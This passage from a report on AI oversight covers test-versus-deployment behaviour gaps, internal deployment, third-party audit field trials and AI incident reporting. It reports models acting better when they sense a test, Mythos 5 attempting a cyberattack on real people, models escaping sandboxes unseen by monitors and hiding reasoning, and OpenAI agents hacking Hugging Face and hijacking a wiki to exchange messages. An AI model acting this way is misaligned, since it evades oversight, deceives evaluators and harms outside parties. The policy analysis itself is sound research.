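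*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests examined how an agent responds to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. In an experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results. A false explanation shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one.

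A smaller experiment found an effect that would mislead an authority more dangerously. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs in an artificial environment, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An authority that saw only the 7% would underestimate the shortcuts by a factor of about five. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work, which peralice calls very tentative, took a couple of days and used one environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

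Evaluators can look for this problem directly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research while working as an assistant in an AI laboratory. AISI also examines whether the model can tell such a simulation from real deployment. AISI could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models in the study but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so it had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did.

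Bad behaviour in a test raises the opposite problem, because a developer might dismiss it by arguing that the model knew nothing was real. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. That is the right policy for a precautionary authority, since a model that is wrong about this can do real damage.

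Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to find out whether it is holding back. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

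The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

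AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

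These results come from models that followed instructions to hide or escape, so they measure ability, not how often models do so unprompted. They still weaken the evidence from a successful test. If a model can solve a hard problem without writing anything down, it could also work out that it is being tested, and the transcript might not show it. Harmless-looking reasoning could somewhat reassure an evaluator in 2024, but it should be less reassuring in 2027.

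Comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, is a promising way to check the tests. But only developers have records of real use, so an authority would need access to a suitable sample.

### Systems already in use inside companies

Most tests take place shortly before a model's public release, when its developer may already have been using it for months. For example, a company might finish training a model in January, start using it internally in February to write code and run experiments, have outside evaluators test it in May, and release it to the public in June. Even a perfect test in May couldn't prevent harm caused by the earlier internal use.

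The version that staff use may also be more dangerous than the one evaluators see. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as permission to change the company's software or start training another model. These systems can change continuously instead of in numbered versions, so a test result may be out of date within weeks. Regulators also lack the evidence that a public product generates, such as user complaints and outside research.

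Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as of January 2026 and found gaps in all of them. Under the EU's rules, a developer must write a detailed report on a model when it places it on the market, but the main document for purely internal systems is a general safety framework. California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries, but they don't define what counts as using a model "extensively", and neither provides an independent way to check the summaries. A proposed federal law would have allowed enforcement only after an external release.

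Events since then have made the gap more serious. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so during safety testing. Testing a dangerous capability can itself be hazardous, so containment has to be ready before the test starts.

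An authority could evaluate a model when the developer's staff first use it, and again when the developer gives it significant new permissions or sees a marked jump in its abilities. Testing every small change would be impractical. The developer would also have to tell the authority that the model exists, and current rules often don't require this in time.

### What an authority should publish

An authority that tests models could publish five results each year without revealing how its tests work. The figures here are invented.

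| Measure | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Testers found 21 of 30 planted flaws |
| False-alarm rate | Testers flagged 3 of 30 sound models |
| Coverage | The authority tested 12 of 20 major models before release, and 4 of the 20 before staff began using them |
| Time and access | Testers had a median of 15 working days, and could train the model in 3 of the 12 cases |
| Decisions changed | Developers delayed 2 releases and strengthened the safeguards of 3 other models |

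The sensitivity is 70%, but with only 30 planted flaws the true figure could be from about 51% to 85%. Narrowing that range to about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 80 flawed models. Someone other than the testers should plant the flaws and keep them secret. They should also vary how they plant them, because AuditBench shows how much the method matters. Developers could train against any set of flawed models that the authority reused too often.

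Coverage can matter as much as sensitivity. Testing 60% of models with a sensitivity of 70% finds about 42% of the hazards, if the untested models are just as likely to be hazardous. Only 14% of hazards would be found before staff started using the models. Coverage can also fall suddenly. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations to improve security and was ready to resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was prudent, but an annual figure should include any models that went untested because of it. Axios reports that rising computing costs and the pace of releases are straining evaluators, which makes gaps in coverage more likely.

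The number of decisions changed is the hardest of the five to interpret, because it leaves out deterrence and because testers could inflate it by demanding trivial changes. If developers had to register their release date and planned safeguards before testing began, the authority could at least tell a release that its test delayed from one that was already late.

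## Field evidence on third-party audits and inspections

Controlled tests can measure whether skilled people find a hazard, but not whether an auditor who finds one will report it or whether the company will then act on it. The best evidence on both questions comes from factories and other workplaces, where researchers compared randomly chosen sites with similar ones and measured what changed. No comparable trial has tested AI audits, though New York City has required one kind since 2023.

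### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who reports to both the plant and the state regulator. Some rules are meant to keep auditors honest. For example, a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can ban auditors who file inaccurate reports.

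Audit prices suggested that these rules were failing. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

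Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose its auditor or dismiss a strict one. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

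Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up readings low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

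Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. Better auditors joining the trial therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the plants with the new rules than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants strongly influenced the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

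The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them stayed above the limit. Plants slightly over the limit probably reduced their pollution less because they had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

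The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers introduced them at every plant in the treatment group at once. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

### More inspections

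The same researchers also tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, 481 of 960 plants received extra inspections. Each of these 481 plants was due one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

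*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which a regulator made extra inspections of plants. The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers had required the regulator to assign these visits at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgement, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' model, inspections targeted by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it is less certain than the trial's main result.

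Random inspections had a larger effect in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible ones it did not pick. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs at the inspected workplaces. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

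The study counted injuries from insurance claims because employers' own injury logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often find that a log is incomplete and make the employer improve it, so recorded injuries can rise even as a workplace becomes safer. An AI audit could have the same effect on a company's incident records.

A larger study of federal inspections found weaker evidence. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces entered in a lottery for inspection. In the prespecified analysis, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. But *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over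 five years.

The 3% is probably too low an estimate of an inspection's effect, because only 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and 24% of the others were inspected within three years anyway. A crude correction gives 3 ÷ (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%. The true effect could be anywhere from 3% to 9%, and that range is a better guide than either published figure alone. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

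The two Gujarat trials had different results because they strengthened different steps of oversight. Extra inspections increased testing, but mostly at plants that were not extreme violators and so faced little risk of a severe penalty. The audit reform improved reporting at all kinds of plants, including the very dirty ones that the regulator was willing to punish. California's inspections may have done better than Gujarat's because they covered only dangerous industries, and because fixing a safety hazard often costs less than cleaning a factory's wastewater.

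### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor that needs a developer's next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues believed that every third-party audit market had this conflict of interest, and in all the markets they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

The Gujarat trial's remedy of randomly assigning auditors is harder to copy for AI because it needs many interchangeable auditors. The trial used 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and each might need months to learn a developer's systems. An authority could instead choose an auditor from a short list, assign it for several years and pay it from a levy on developers. This would remove the developer's control over the auditor's income without requiring dozens of auditors.

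Repeat checks are also harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but joint exercises by government AI institutes showed that two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model. An authority should therefore look at the direction of the differences as well as their size. Honest errors should go in both directions, but under Gujarat's old rules the auditors' readings were too low by 0.30 standard deviations on average.

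The inspection trials suggest sending most inspectors where officials expect the worst hazards. An authority should still choose some inspections at random, to find hazards that officials did not expect. Gujarat's officials targeted their visits well, but Duflo and colleagues found that those officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

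New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

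The audit compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for closer review. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law. The law relies on publicity to improve the tools, because applicants can avoid employers with bad results.

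*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether applicants could find those results. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
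| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both. The law does not cover every employer or every tool, so these figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision.

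An audit may therefore be missing for many reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have put the report somewhere hard to find, sent its notice to applicants by email, or decided not to publish a report it already has. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

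The true compliance rate could be high or low, because the documents the students found don't show how many of the 267 employers with openings in the city used a covered tool. The 14 published audits would mean 88% compliance if 16 employers used one, but only 13% if 107 did.

The researchers emailed the employers, but the replies did not settle the question. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behavior, though not necessarily to applicants' benefit, and a count of published audits would not show the change.

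The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began searching. *Null Compliance* doesn't treat this as proof of selective publication, but employers have a clear incentive to withhold low ratios, which applicants could use as evidence in discrimination lawsuits.

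Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every bias audit they could find that was public in early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. A larger collection gives a better picture of what employers publish, but it can't correct for the audits they don't publish.

### An audit of the enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

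The most useful finding came when state auditors repeated the city's review of 32 companies. City officials had found one problem, and the state auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. Some of the 17 might not survive a legal challenge, since employers have so much freedom to say the law does not cover them. But even if only half were violations, the city would have missed most of them.

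The city received just two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The complaint system also misdirected 75% of the 12 test calls made by state auditors. The Comptroller's office, in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

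In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the expected fine, which seems to have been small for employers. The law's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year-long violation. If the city detects one violation in 17, an employer that is certain to be reviewed faces an expected fine of at most about $32,000. Most employers were never reviewed, so their expected fine was far lower. The legal fees from publishing a bad audit could easily exceed the expected fine.

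The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but better complaint handling would not solve the problem of coverage. The city could solve it by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to file a short public statement that either links to an audit or explains why the law does not apply. A missing statement would then be a violation, and officials could check a random sample of the exemptions.

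California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, depends less on how companies describe themselves. Its main duties apply to developers whose training compute and annual revenue exceed fixed thresholds. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Outsiders can therefore tell fairly easily which companies must have a framework, but they need access to a company to check whether it follows its framework.

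### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading developers have given outside evaluators this kind of access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

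| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can examine | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | The plant, on three visits a year | The plant and the regulator | The regulator, which can close the plant |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The tool's results, but usually not the model or its training data | The public, if the employer publishes the report | The employer, which may keep using the tool |
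| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Much of what an employee can see | The public, after narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each organisation | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The public, after redactions and possible delays | OpenAI |

Access is the greatest strength of both arrangements. An evaluator inside a company can see models that staff already use, which Kwon and Casper identified as a gap in current rules. The evaluator might also learn that a team ignored a warning, or that a safeguard in the published framework does not exist. METR also has six people at Anthropic, more than the EU's AI Office could easily spare for one developer.

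The arrangements are weaker on independence. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can restrict a bank's business, and the bank can't choose a different examiner. METR can publish a damning report, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead with a release. An evaluator that relied on a developer's fees, computing credits or goodwill would have some of the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors, so evaluators should publish what they receive from each company.

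The publication terms could also limit what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But a two-month delay could mean that a warning about a model comes out only after the model's release. Evaluators could report how much text the company removed, how long it delayed publication and whether the redactions affected their main conclusions.

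Because METR works with both companies, it can compare their practices, and a bad relationship with one would not end its access to the other. But any blind spot in its methods would affect both. OpenAI's use of four organisations offers some protection against this, but only if their scopes overlap enough to check one assessor's work against another's.

Both arrangements are too new to show whether they change what the companies do. SB 53 offers a good first test. Embedded evaluators could list each checkable promise in a company's published framework, such as running a certain test before release, and report how many the company kept. A company that kept 18 of 20 promises would look better than one that kept 12, even if the two it broke were the most important.

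### Measures of audit quality

The simplest measure of an auditor's independence is who chooses it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. Every audit report could briefly state these facts, along with the share of the auditor's income that comes from the company. They don't prove whether an audit is honest, but the Gujarat trial shows that the same auditors can behave very differently when these arrangements change.

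An authority should also publish the share of audit findings that someone else rechecks, and how often the second result differs. The share need not be large. If 20% of results are rechecked at random, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵), and an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance. Rechecks should include results that the auditor reported as good, because those are the ones a lenient auditor would falsify. The Comptroller's review of the same 32 companies showed that regulators need rechecking as well.

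The share of problems that the company corrects is closer to an outcome, but it is easy to misuse. In the invented case of the medicine assistant, the company could fix 59 of the red team's 60 findings, leave the dosage fault, and report a correction rate of 98% while the assistant still recommended double doses. Auditors should therefore report severe problems separately and retest each correction themselves.

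Agreement between auditors can help estimate what both have missed. Suppose two auditors examine the same system without consulting each other. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's faults (10 of 20), so it probably found about half of all the faults. That implies a total of about 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

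Together the auditors found 25 different faults, so they probably missed about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the auditors work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for all the auditors to find, the true number missed is higher.

Hiring tools would be a good place to test whether paying AI auditors independently makes them more honest, because there are many employers and the audits are fairly simple. A city could randomly assign some employers an auditor paid from a central fund, let the others hire their own, and then recheck both groups' results. About 40 audits in each group would probably be enough to detect an effect on false passes as large as the one in Gujarat. Employers had already published more audits than that by November 2024. Testing whether the tools then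 treated applicants more fairly would take a larger trial and a rule that lets the city act on bad results.

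## Incident reports and monitoring of deployed systems

Tests and audits examine an AI system at chosen moments. Incident reporting and post-deployment monitoring cover the rest of its use, when users and attackers may expose hazards that no examiner thought of. The third factor in the oversight chain is the chance that the authority hears about these hazards. This chance is hard to measure because an authority's files contain only reported incidents. A year without reports may mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed, or that companies kept quiet.

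### Who must report, and by when

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
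| Trigger | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
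| Publication | None required | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report |
| Near misses | Mostly not covered | Covered only if a model deceives its developer | The same as in California |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not define this in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines. Companies that sign the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code also allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Each period starts when the company becomes aware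 of the incident, so the deadlines don't apply to incidents it never notices.

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Until then, the Act does not require most companies that build products on general-purpose models to report incidents, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, may.

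*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

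Arnold and Llerena object that judging whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe requires an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt.

With a broader trigger, small offices would receive many reports about harmless events, and their staff might start to ignore them. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports brief and allowing companies to file the less urgent ones periodically. That seems workable for the few developers of the most capable models, but it would be harder for the thousands of companies that use those models in their own products.

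### Three incidents at OpenAI

Incidents that became public in 2026 show how much the law leaves to the company involved. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, and used it to exchange messages. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

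Other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, Euractiv, and a chronology by Cornelißen. Where a source gives the date only as May, the lag is counted from 31 May, so the true lag may be up to 30 days longer.

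| | Hugging Face | DSEwiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | Began by May | May |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
| When OpenAI knew | Warning signs from 26 May; link to the break-in found on 20 July | Weeks before 5 September; exact date unknown | Unknown |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 4 September by researchers; 5 September by OpenAI | 11 September by researchers |
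| Report to the AI Office | Yes; date unknown | Sources disagree | No formal report by 18 September |
| Lag from event to public disclosure | 5 days | At least 96 days | At least 103 days |
| Lag from OpenAI's knowledge to its own disclosure | 1 day from finding the link; 56 days from the earliest warning sign | "Weeks" | Unknown |
| Lag from event to the authority's knowledge | At most 20 days | Unknown | Unknown; at least 110 days without a formal report |

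Outsiders were the first to expose all three incidents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in and notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as the culprits four days later. It is less clear who discovered the DSEwiki incident. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers, but also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything. Both can be true if OpenAI learned of the takeover from the researchers, or from its own investigation after the July break-in.

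The dates on which the AI Office received reports matter most for judging whether the law works, but they are the hardest to establish. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. But Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Benifei may not have known about a confidential message to the AI Office. The 20 days in the table run from the start of the break-in to the official's statement, and any notice given in that time may have been only informal.

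It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the DSEwiki incident to the Commission. TNW and Fortune (2026) say that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says only that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki, so the confirmed report might have been about Hugging Face. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing the subject of each report, when the company became aware of the incident and when the report arrived. Publishing these details need not reveal a trade secret.

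### When does a company become aware?

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. On 26 May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to a test of hacking ability but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and strengthened some controls, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

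The code's five-day deadline gives very different results depending on which of these dates counts:

| If OpenAI became aware on | The report was due by | Time before or after the break-in began on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 31 May | 41 days before |
| 5 July | 10 July | 1 day before |
| 20 July | 25 July | 14 days after |

The natural reading is 20 July, since the earlier events had caused no known harm outside OpenAI. But a rule requiring reports of near misses would have given the AI Office up to six weeks' warning. The Office probably couldn't have prevented the break-in, because it had no power to enforce the rules until August. A duty to report might still have made a difference inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to write an account of the May events and decide whether to send it to the Office. Leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance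 of the agents' communications in early July.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Sharing a report on the May events with other developers might have led them to check their own tests earlier.

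OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but the people who received it let the test go on. Better monitoring would have done little to change that decision. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the agents ran without those guardrails so that the test could measure their full ability.

Monitoring every test is also difficult because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that spotting bad behaviour in one record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. Suppose a company runs five million tasks, and agents misbehave seriously in five of them. A monitor that catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 5,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for each real one. The company would need a reliable way to sort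 the alarms before anyone could investigate them.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's incident-reporting duty covered the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters argues that it probably did not, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The small-business association DIGITAL SME disagrees with Küsters because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

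The warning is well founded, because the duty would depend on which models a company happened to include in its test. OpenAI's unreleased research model did most of the hacking. If OpenAI had tested only that model, there would be no argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the damage might have been much the same.

The DSEwiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so it fits none of the code's categories clearly and has no obvious reporting deadline. American law adds little. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws arguably don't cover even the Hugging Face break-in, because it caused limited damage and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In September OpenAI announced a voluntary internal framework for reporting such misbehaviour faster.

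The AI Office has other ways to learn of incidents. Since August it has had channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on general-purpose models, and confidential tips from people who work with AI providers, according to Yicai. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that by mid-October the office had also sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Commission officials had warned in September that they could recall a model, which gives companies a reason to answer fully. Requests for information work well after an incident becomes public, but officials can't ask about an incident they have never heard of, so the whistleblower channel may be the most valuable of these tools.

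### What 480 public incidents show

Three incidents at one company can't show how often companies find their own failures. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 incidents by limiting the period to 2020–2026 and removing cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used keywords and database fields to look for signs that companies had followed the EU's AI Act and data-protection law, and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

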